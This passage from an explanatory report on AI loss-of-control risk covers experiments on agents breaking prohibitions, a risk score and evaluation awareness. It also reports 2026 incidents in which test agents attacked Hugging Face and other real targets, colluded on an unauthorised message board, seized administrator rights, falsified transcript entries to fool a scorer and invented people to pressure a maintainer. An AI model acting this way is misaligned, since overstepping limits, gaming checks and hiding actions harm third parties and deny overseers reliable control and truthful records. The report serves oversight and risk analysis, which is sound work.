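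Ying and colleagues varied three conditions, each with two levels. To create goal pressure, they added urgency, such as an approaching release date, without changing the agent's permissions. To weaken the constraints, they replaced the agent's record partway through with a summary that left out the prohibitions. To create an unsafe opportunity, they waited until the agent had done the first permitted steps, then gave it a new tool that could carry out a forbidden action. The agent never needed this tool, because it could always end the task safely, if necessary by reporting that it was blocked. They ran all eight combinations on six kinds of task with five models, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs.

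| Constraints | Unsafe opportunity | Runs with loss of control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Intact | Yes | 9.3% | 6.5–13.2% |
| Weakened | No | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Weakened | Yes | 55.0% | 49.3–60.5% |

Averaged over the other conditions, the opportunity raised the rate by 32.2 percentage points, weakened constraints raised it by 22.8, and goal pressure raised it by 3.2. Pressure had a larger effect when the other two conditions were both present, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

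Without the opportunity, the agent had no forbidden action available, so no run could have counted as loss of control. The design therefore guarantees the two zeros, and they are not evidence about the models. The zeros also largely explain why the two conditions together have a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, a result that Ying and colleagues stress. The informative comparison is between the two rows with an opportunity, where weakening the constraints raised the rate by 45.7 points.

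Ying and colleagues then tested the worst combination, with all three conditions present, on ten new kinds of task. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When the researchers repeated the runs with the original instructions visible throughout, no agent broke the rules. In four of the ten tasks, they also tried a summary that kept the prohibitions, and again no agent broke the rules. With summaries that left out the prohibitions, the rate in those four tasks was 87%. This is not evidence of a stronger effect than the 62%, because it comes from the same runs and covers only the four tasks with the highest rates.

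In the original six tasks, agents sometimes broke constraints even when their instructions were intact. The published rates by task and model imply that all 28 of these violations came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own organisation's resources. If the documented checks failed, it was supposed to report that it was blocked. With the prohibition visible and an outside source available, two models obeyed in all ten of their runs, two disobeyed in all ten, and the fifth disobeyed in eight. The agents seem to have run out of permitted ways to succeed, which also happened in several of the incidents that Bouke examined for the competing-hazards model. A company whose summaries kept every rule could therefore still see violations from agents that get stuck.

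The 55% and 62% figures mostly describe agents that nobody had reminded of the rules. In the new task where every run went wrong, the operator had asked for a plan to return a live service to an earlier version, and had told the agent to wait for approval before carrying it out. The summary said only that the objective was to recover the service and that an earlier version was available. A new employee given only that note might well have gone ahead. The results show how agents act on incomplete instructions, and are weaker evidence that they ignore rules they know. Since the experimenters removed the prohibitions deliberately, the results also don't show how often ordinary summarising software would omit them.

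### A score that predicts failures

Huang and colleagues study agents that act against their operators' intentions. They give each model a score on three factors and multiply the results:

$$\text{score} = M \times C \times E.$$

| Factor | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive ($M$) | Exploring beyond the task, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring AI over people, telling users what they want to hear |
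| Harm-enabling capability ($C$) | Working autonomously, cyberattacks, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion ($E$) | Recognising its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, interfering with the monitor |

The table lists 13 aspects, which 29 sets of tasks measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Each factor is the average of its aspects. Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12. The factors resemble the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues name, but include evasion instead of the setting. The score therefore does not depend on what a company lets the model access.

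To test whether the score predicts anything, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in four risk domains, with 20 versions of each. An agent failed a case if it did the harmful thing the scenario specified and another language model, acting as a monitor, did not detect it.

| Risk domain | What the agent does when it fails | Correlation between score and failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misevolution | Extends its own abilities or reach without permission | 0.51 |
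| Malicious competition | Harms other agents to gain an advantage | 0.55 |
| Covert scheming | Pursues a hidden aim behind apparently obedient work | 0.62 |
| Cooperative subversion | Gets round restrictions by working with other AI systems | 0.64 |

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. These figures compare each model's score for one scenario, based on the aspects relevant to it, with its failure rate in that scenario. Over all four domains the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. When Huang and colleagues compared each model's overall score with its average failure rate, the correlation rose to 0.84. That figure comes from 13 models, five of them from the Qwen family. Even if the models were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about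 0.54 to 0.95.

The 400 outcome cases were separate from the 29 sets of tasks, and the formula has no weights that the researchers could have tuned to fit the outcomes. In that sense they tested the score on unseen cases. But they measured the score and the outcomes on the same models, and they report no test on held-out models. Each scenario also combines one aspect from each factor, so the outcome cases and the scoring tasks partly measure the same things. A model that is good at deceiving monitors in one set of tests will probably be good at it in another. A stronger test would fix the score for a new model first, then compare it with the model's failures in scenarios another team wrote.

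A study by Li, Fung and colleagues gives some reason to expect a harder test to give a weaker result. They ran twelve models on four existing sets of safety tests and found no sign of agreement between the sets on which models were safest. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The four sets covered three kinds of risk, so part of the disagreement may mean that models are safe in some ways and unsafe in others. If so, that is also a reason to look at the three factors separately instead of relying on their product.

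Huang and colleagues used the separate results to try to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer. It initially failed 32% of the cases. Extra training on its three weakest motive aspects reduced this to 25%, as much as training on all five, with less damage to its general abilities. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate to 30% alone and to 22% when combined with the extra training. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. However, it comes from only one model, which still failed more than a fifth of the cases.

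### Which links have support

The broadest assessment of such experiments is the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. They then combined the studies to reach a verdict on each of eight properties that an AI system might need in order to escape control.

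| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Six assessments for, one against |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training goal) | Weakly plausible | Two for, with low rates in one |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Three for, mostly on technical tasks |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Two for, both in staged crises |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Two for, in controlled conditions |
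| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | Weakly plausible | One for, which may show something else |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | One for, one against |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Three for, three against |

Deception has the strongest experimental support. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly plausible", and it kept that rating when they worked out how a stricter reviewer would have scored the studies, while the other "weakly plausible" verdicts dropped to "speculative". However, most of the deception experiments strongly prompted the model towards deception. Replication has much less support. One team reported that models could copy themselves, and another found that models fell short on the necessary subtasks. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles.

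No study received the top mark for carrying over to real use. The marking required judgement, and the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 60% of the marks, although nearly all disagreements were between neighbouring marks. They had favoured influential studies when choosing the sample, which probably skewed it towards striking positive results.

The review covers studies found by August 2025, so it includes neither *The Missing Boundary* nor the behavioural score. The score covers several of the same properties and has the same main weakness, its reliance on staged scenarios. *The Missing Boundary* fits less easily, because Uuk and colleagues restricted their review to systems that actively resist control, and none of the eight properties concerns an agent that simply forgets a rule. The clearest experimental result about ordinary work therefore concerns a link that the main review of the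 evidence doesn't include. By the review's criteria, the experiment would probably do well on measurement, because fixed rules decided whether each run broke a limit, but less well on whether its results carry over to real use.

The conclusion about situational awareness may be the first to become outdated. It depended partly on whether models understood their situation or had only memorised public tests, and there is now more evidence that newer models can recognise when they are being tested.

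### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell tests from real use. They also found that the results were sensitive to the method. Changing which model produced the examples of real use could change the ranking of the models under test, and a question that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

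A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and counted how often they mentioned a possible test in their visible reasoning. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs on hazardous tasks were unsafe when it mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% when it didn't. The difference was in the same direction for the other two open-weight models that could be compared. But one model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then did the unsafe task anyway. More obviously dangerous tasks may also have prompted both suspicion and caution, so the suspicion itself may not have made the runs safer.

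The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the more the test result is distorted. Suppose suspicion lowers a model's unsafe rate from 39% to 24% and never arises in real use. If it arises in a fifth of test runs, the test will give a rate of 36%, close to the real 39%. If it arises in four-fifths, the test will give 27%. Analysts can't easily tell how common suspicion is, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic.

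Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme and observed less covert behaviour, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

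One response is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared conventional evaluations and simulated deployments with production traffic, using GPT-5.2. The conventional evaluations produced much more evaluation awareness than real traffic did. The simulated deployments came much closer, within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures, though that still leaves room for a gap.

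Ying and colleagues' design also partly guards against the effects of models suspecting a test. They compared runs in the same simulated environment, so suspicion that was equal in both conditions would be less likely to explain the difference between them. But an explicit prohibition next to a tempting tool may itself look like a test, in which case the models may have obeyed the visible rules more reliably than they would in real work.

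### From test results to real use

Even if no model could recognise a test, the experiments would still differ from real work. Ying and colleagues' agents never touched a real system, and in the task of returning a service to an earlier version, the violation came on the agent's third turn, whereas the billing agent took several thousand actions. The experimenters reproduced the loss of instructions that can happen in a long job, but not the long job itself. This lets them isolate the cause, but it leaves out early mistakes that build up and rules that remain in the record but are buried under days of work. Li, Fung and colleagues cite a study in which models' refusal rates for harmful requests shifted by 30–70% when the text was very long, which suggests that length matters even if no rule disappears.

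Huang and colleagues' scenarios have a different weakness, because some prompts invite the behaviour. In one, the agent had standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program that the user wanted deleted. A model that complied was following a harmful instruction from one party and deceiving another. That is a danger if somebody gives an agent such instructions, but it reveals little about whether the agent would develop a hidden aim on its own.

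Small changes to a test can have large effects on its results. Li, Fung and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A company might find this encouraging, since it suggests that limiting access works. But it also makes it hard for an analyst to choose one number for a risk model, because either figure could be wrong for a company whose agents have a slightly different set of tools.

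The scores also can't be read as probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' tests, no model scored above 0.17, but Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases. That 32% is also an average over scenarios the researchers chose. Ying and colleagues likewise write that their models' average rates "are not deployment rates", because the design gives all eight conditions equal weight. To use their results, a company would need to know how often each condition occurs in its own work.

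Suppose half of the company's long runs offer an unsafe opportunity, and the summary has lost the relevant rule in 2% of those. If agents break the rules 55% of the time when the rule is missing and never when it is present, as in the ten new tasks, the share of runs with a violation is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.55 \approx 0.6\%.$$

If they also break a visible rule 9.3% of the time, as in the original six tasks, the share is

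$$0.5 \times (0.02 \times 0.55 + 0.98 \times 0.093) \approx 5.1\%.$$

The shares of 50% and 2% are invented, but the ninefold gap between the answers comes from the experiment. The gap depends almost entirely on how often real agents encounter situations like the one with the missing file.

The experimenters mostly accept these limits and defend more modest uses of their work. Huang and colleagues agree that more realistic simulations are necessary, and propose using the score to decide which models and scenarios deserve closer attention. Ying and colleagues recommend that software store an agent's prohibitions separately and never drop them when summarising. This advice doesn't depend on the exact rate, since the summaries that kept the rules worked in every run.

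Uuk and colleagues reply more generally that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, so weak evidence partly reflects what is safe to study. They also warn that the models in their review were already a generation old, and that artificial tests may understate the real risk. These are good reasons not to be reassured by weak evidence. But the evidence is still weak, and a property that nobody can test realistically will remain uncertain however many simulations people run.

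A company can avoid some of these limits by testing its own set-up. The billing company could have collected the summaries its agent wrote during earlier jobs and counted how many still contained the rule about folders. It could then have given the agent a copy of the database, the same power to publish folders and a failing test that no permitted change would fix, and left it to work for a weekend.

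## Incidents of 2026 and the search for warning signs

In two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents were being tested on hacking exercises at OpenAI and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) when they started to act against real people and organisations. Unlike laboratory experiments, the records of these incidents show what the agents did outside a simulated environment and how long people took to notice, but they are much less useful for estimating how often agents behave like this.

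### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. It intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access.

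For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two of them were from METR and one was from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of these exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

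According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
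| May | Agents in training runs left notes for each other and reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw some of this in late May. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over an internal service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Their activity put the service out of action. | Staff found the administrator access, closed the route and restarted the tests. |
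| 8–10 July | They regained internet access and built a new message board. | It did not detect this at the time. |
| 11–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face. | It did not detect this at the time. |
| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert led staff to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face. |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the attack began and six days after it ended. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face, which had announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had broken in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

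OpenAI's supervisors therefore did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted fairly quickly. On 20 July it began shutting down the test and cutting network access, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more version from the same family still running.

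Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. Its responders knew about the message board by 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. In terms of Leveson's control theory, OpenAI received the feedback, but the people who could have stopped the tests misunderstood what the agents were doing.

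### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were probably trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks; ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag.

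OpenAI's own accounts place more emphasis on the search for solutions. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, in case the scorer made a certain check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so no part of the attack improved their scores.

The difference matters for prevention. If agents are trying to get answers, a company can keep the answers out of their reach, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. Letting an agent report that its task was impossible, and scoring that report as a success at least when it was true, might have helped more.

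Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer, and that others wanted credentials or tools the whole group could use. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

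Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a false entry, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated scorer, and the investigators rarely found signs that an agent wanted to deceive people. But people investigating an incident read the same transcripts, so a method for fooling a scorer would mislead them too.

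These findings warrant caution for several reasons. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and agreed on a list of seven questions, which did not cover its safeguards, its own response or the earlier events in training. It could also remove confidential details, though the investigators report that they noted any other removal important to their conclusions. A larger problem was the amount of material. Reading only the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, at ten seconds each, would take one person 175 hours, and many of the transcripts were far longer than any book.

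The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of lying by these agents, but were not confident that they would have noticed it. Even the independent investigation could not avoid using a reviewer that shared a weakness with what it reviewed.

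### AISI's tests and later disclosures

AISI found its own incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

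Most of these belonged to one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

AISI responded faster than OpenAI, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring these tests as they ran.

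AISI had also made the task harder than it intended, because mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. As at OpenAI, an impossible task seems to have pushed agents towards forbidden routes. This can't be the full explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Hindustan Times lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from security tests that the company had connected to the internet by mistake. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. In a third, an internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task, then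 stopped. The fourth involved the early version of Opus 4.6 that had tried and failed to abort its task.

These cases complicate the problem of models that behave better when they recognise a test. A model that believes it is being tested may also do real damage because it mistakes a real company for part of the exercise. AISI could not establish when its agents realised they were dealing with real people, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

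The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November had much less serious effects. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, but it never ran them. A missing rule does not explain why the agent wrote such scripts, although the incident resembles the experiments in which agents lost their instructions. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behavior was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

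### What counts as a control incident

In October, three US agencies published a definition that covers most of these events. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a control incident has three elements:

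- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary instructed them to take those actions.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator uses to limit the task or to keep it under human oversight.

The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". An executive order had told US agencies to use that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the term does not imply that the agents are superhuman.

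An event can count even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed and the limit was only implicit. The billing agent's weekend leak would therefore probably count. The company had allowed the agent to create public folders, but nobody moving a billing system expects customer records to end up in one. If the agent had instead obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a file, the leak would not count, because the action would have been instructed, though a cybersecurity team would still have to deal with it.

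NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent that made an unauthorised payment with its operator's money might cause only a control incident.

The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The email scripts seem to fit, because the agent wrote them but did not run them, though writing them was arguably a significant action in itself. The definition does not specify what counts as "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as future work, so two companies could still count the same event differently.

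The Hugging Face attack also shows that "uninstructed" is ambiguous. Agents that joined the message board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. The agents giving the assignments were not the operator, and it is unclear whether they were an adversary. The attack as a whole still counts as uninstructed, since nobody told the first agents to start it. But if one company's agent followed a request from another company's misbehaving agent, the first company might reasonably classify the event as an outside attack.

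### Which steps the scenario models had described

Several parts of the July incident had appeared in earlier models. Analysts had long described agents that exploit flaws in scoring, and Alibaba's researchers had reported a less serious case in December 2025, when an agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. *AI 2027* included a company that kept using a model after warning signs, but its managers understood the warning and voted to continue, while OpenAI's staff did not recognise the signs as a warning. This failure of recognition may be the more useful explanation for other companies, since few of them have a committee that votes on such decisions.

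The models were less useful for explaining how the agents formed a group. In *AI 2027*, the copies of one model share a hidden aim. At OpenAI, agents with different tasks formed a group because many of them were stuck, even though OpenAI had tried to keep their runs apart. Chin's profile of sudden loss of control involves a single agent, and in his profile with several agents the loss is gradual. Barrett and colleagues left groups of agents out of their 2025 checklist of causes. An analyst who assumed that separate runs would fail independently would have been badly wrong.

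The same thing happened on a smaller scale at AISI, where one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In both cases, the evaluators thought they were running many separate tests, but what agents left behind in one test was available to agents in others.

| Step in scenarios of severe loss of control | What happened in July |
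|---|---|
| Agents evade restrictions on what they can reach. | This happened at OpenAI. |
| They gain control of the developer's own systems. | They gained administrator access to a research cluster. |
| They hide their actions from the people in charge. | They falsified some records, mainly to fool a scorer. |
| They copy the model to machines outside the developer's control. | None of the 16 events in OpenAI's published timeline involves this. |
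| They shape a successor that shares their aims. | None of the 16 events involves this either. |
| People can no longer shut the model down. | OpenAI shut it down and locked its files away. |

The last three steps would make a loss of control permanent. The agents had some of the access needed for the earlier steps, but they used it to pursue a better score. This is only slightly reassuring, because they had no reason to pursue anything else. The incident is therefore evidence of what agents can do together, how persistent they are and how slowly people react, but it is hardly any evidence that models are inclined to escape.

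### How serious the incidents were

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long. Five months later, a group of agents pursued one project for several days. Agents tend to lose track of long tasks, and the group partly overcame this by keeping notes on the message board, where other agents could continue the work after a run ended. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a successor with a larger budget. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even one very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

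This refutes only part of the February judgement. The agents depended on OpenAI for all their computing, they got in each other's way, and their activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended. An agent trying to survive outside a developer's control would have to find its own computing power and keep paying for it. But a test of one agent's endurance will underestimate what many agents can do if they share notes.

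By September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was using a more practical threshold. Its first report to the General Assembly described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents by that standard from 8 July until at least 20 July, but not by the *International AI Safety Report*'s standard, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, using the term in something like the panel's sense.

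AISI was more careful about its own case. It said the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, but that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions and could not tell how likely they were elsewhere. OpenAI described the July attack differently in two accounts on the same day. In the shorter account, it called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In the technical report, it called the attack an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

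The combination of conditions may not have been "rare" in this test. The test contained almost 200 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, OpenAI was running an unusually persistent model, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, these three conditions were bound to occur together somewhere. The combination may still be rare in ordinary use, where fewer tasks are impossible and more safeguards are on.

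### Why the incidents do not give a rate

For the July attack, the proportion of bad runs depends almost entirely on which total one divides by.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | Roughly 1–4% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | 58% |
| Those on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

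These figures don't measure the chance that a new agent would attack somebody, because the agents influenced each other. The 700 participants are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. If the first few had never found a way to communicate, there might have been no participants.

AISI's figures seem better suited to calculating a rate, because it published the number of runs. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models didn't misbehave in any run. But these runs weren't independent either, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

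The conditions were also unusual. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading ten in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is OpenAI's measurement of its own product in a single test, but it suggests that estimates that apply a rate from one setting to another could be wrong by a factor of 100.

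Outside such tests, nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. If people notice a fraction $q$ of incidents and publish a fraction $r$ of those they notice, then $D$ published incidents imply a true number of about

$$N = \frac{D}{q \times r}.$$

Ten published incidents would mean 40 real ones if both fractions were a half, and 200 if people noticed only a tenth and the other fraction stayed at a half. The July record gives some reason to suspect that $q$ is low. OpenAI's agents had been using message boards for two months before the company understood what they were, and AISI is now searching its old tests for behaviour it may have missed.

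The fractions also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The news about Hugging Face came out during those 30 days, and afterwards more people were probably looking for such cases and more journalists were writing about them. More people were also using agents. Either the added attention or the added use could easily explain the 8% increase, without any change in how agents behave.

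Analysts can still use the incidents to correct a risk model. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a step is possible, and the July attack showed that separate runs can cooperate. It also provides measured delays. For example, the developer took eight days to notice the attack by its own agents, which gives an analyst who had assumed detection within an hour one counterexample.

### Indicators and warnings

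Even if a company can't use past incidents to estimate how likely the next one is, they might help it see one coming. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed adapting "indications and warning" to loss of control. Intelligence agencies developed this technique to avoid surprise attacks. An army has to move fuel and cancel leave before it invades, and an observer can watch for those signs without knowing what its generals have decided.

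The analyst starts with a scenario and works backwards to the events that would have to come before the harm. Each event that somebody could observe becomes an indicator, and the analyst sets a threshold at which it counts. Somebody then has to watch for it. Finally, an analyst judges whether the indicators together form a pattern and takes that judgement to a person with the authority to act. Indications become a warning only at this last step.

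The July record suggests two indicators that a developer could have used:

- Agents in separate runs exchange messages without permission.
- An agent obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it.

The reason for combining them is that one indicator alone is often a false alarm. Suppose that one test in 100 is heading towards a serious incident, that each indicator appears in 90% of those tests, and that each also appears in 5% of harmless ones. After one indicator, the chance of a serious incident is

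$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

If the second indicator appears as well, and the two are independent within each kind of test, the chance rises to about 77%. A company might reasonably keep a test running at 15%, but hardly at 77%. These figures are invented. Real indicators would be correlated, since an agent with administrator rights can set up a message board more easily, so the second would raise the chance by less than calculated here.

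Both indicators would have been present before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team saw the messages in late May, responders saw them again on 27 June, and staff found the administrator access on 5 July. If OpenAI had required a senior review before resuming tests whenever both indicators were present, the review would have been due before tests restarted on 7 July, four days before the attack. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

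But this test is too easy, because the indicators were chosen after the event. A fair test would set them in advance and count how often they appeared in runs where nothing serious followed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run, so the first indicator might have appeared so often that staff learned to ignore it. The second indicator looks more useful, since few harmless tests should end with an agent in charge of the company's infrastructure.

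Indicators of this kind would have helped AISI much less. Its incident had no comparable build-up over weeks, and the agents needed no unusual access because AISI had already put them on the internet. AISI's most useful warning came from OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that it had played a part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI's agents began to misbehave four days later, and one model was involved in both incidents. AISI admits that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

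A warning is also useful only if somebody is ready to act on it. RAND's 2025 proposals for emergency preparation cover detecting a loss of control, escalating reports of it and containing it. Escalation was the weakest of these at OpenAI. A monitoring tool detected the activity two weeks before the attack, but on-call staff decided to let the run continue. More monitoring would have given the same staff more alerts to judge, but no guidance on when to contact somebody more senior.

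NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations agree on indicators and severity levels for control incidents and near misses beforehand, run drills, and verify that containment works before they let agents resume. OpenAI closed the route it had found in early July, but agents reached the internet again by a second route a day after the tests restarted. If OpenAI had first run agents in the repaired system under close watch, it might have found the second route before they used it against anyone.

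The agencies also ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but these practices are voluntary, so any duty to report has to come from legislation. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Hugging Face had to discover the July attack itself. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI told the company who was behind it. Organisations could practise notifying victims by giving staff an hour to find the right person to call at a company that, in the drill, their agents have just broken into.

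## Scenario models in European law and developers' risk reports

The American incident practices are voluntary, but EU law requires developers to look for dangerous scenarios before an incident happens. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models' high-impact capabilities. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A provider therefore has to work out what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be, the same three questions as in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk.

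A risk counts as systemic only if it could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale, so the billing company's leak would not qualify by itself. But if 50,000 companies left the same agent alone every weekend, and each had a leak one weekend in 300 (the invented rate from the earlier event tree), there would be about 170 leaks each weekend. The company that made the model, rather than the companies using it, would have the duty to anticipate them.

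### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act does not specify a method, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides one in its chapter on safety and security.

| Step | What a provider that signs must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measure 2.1) | Consider four named risks, including loss of control, and search for others | Which other risks are systemic |
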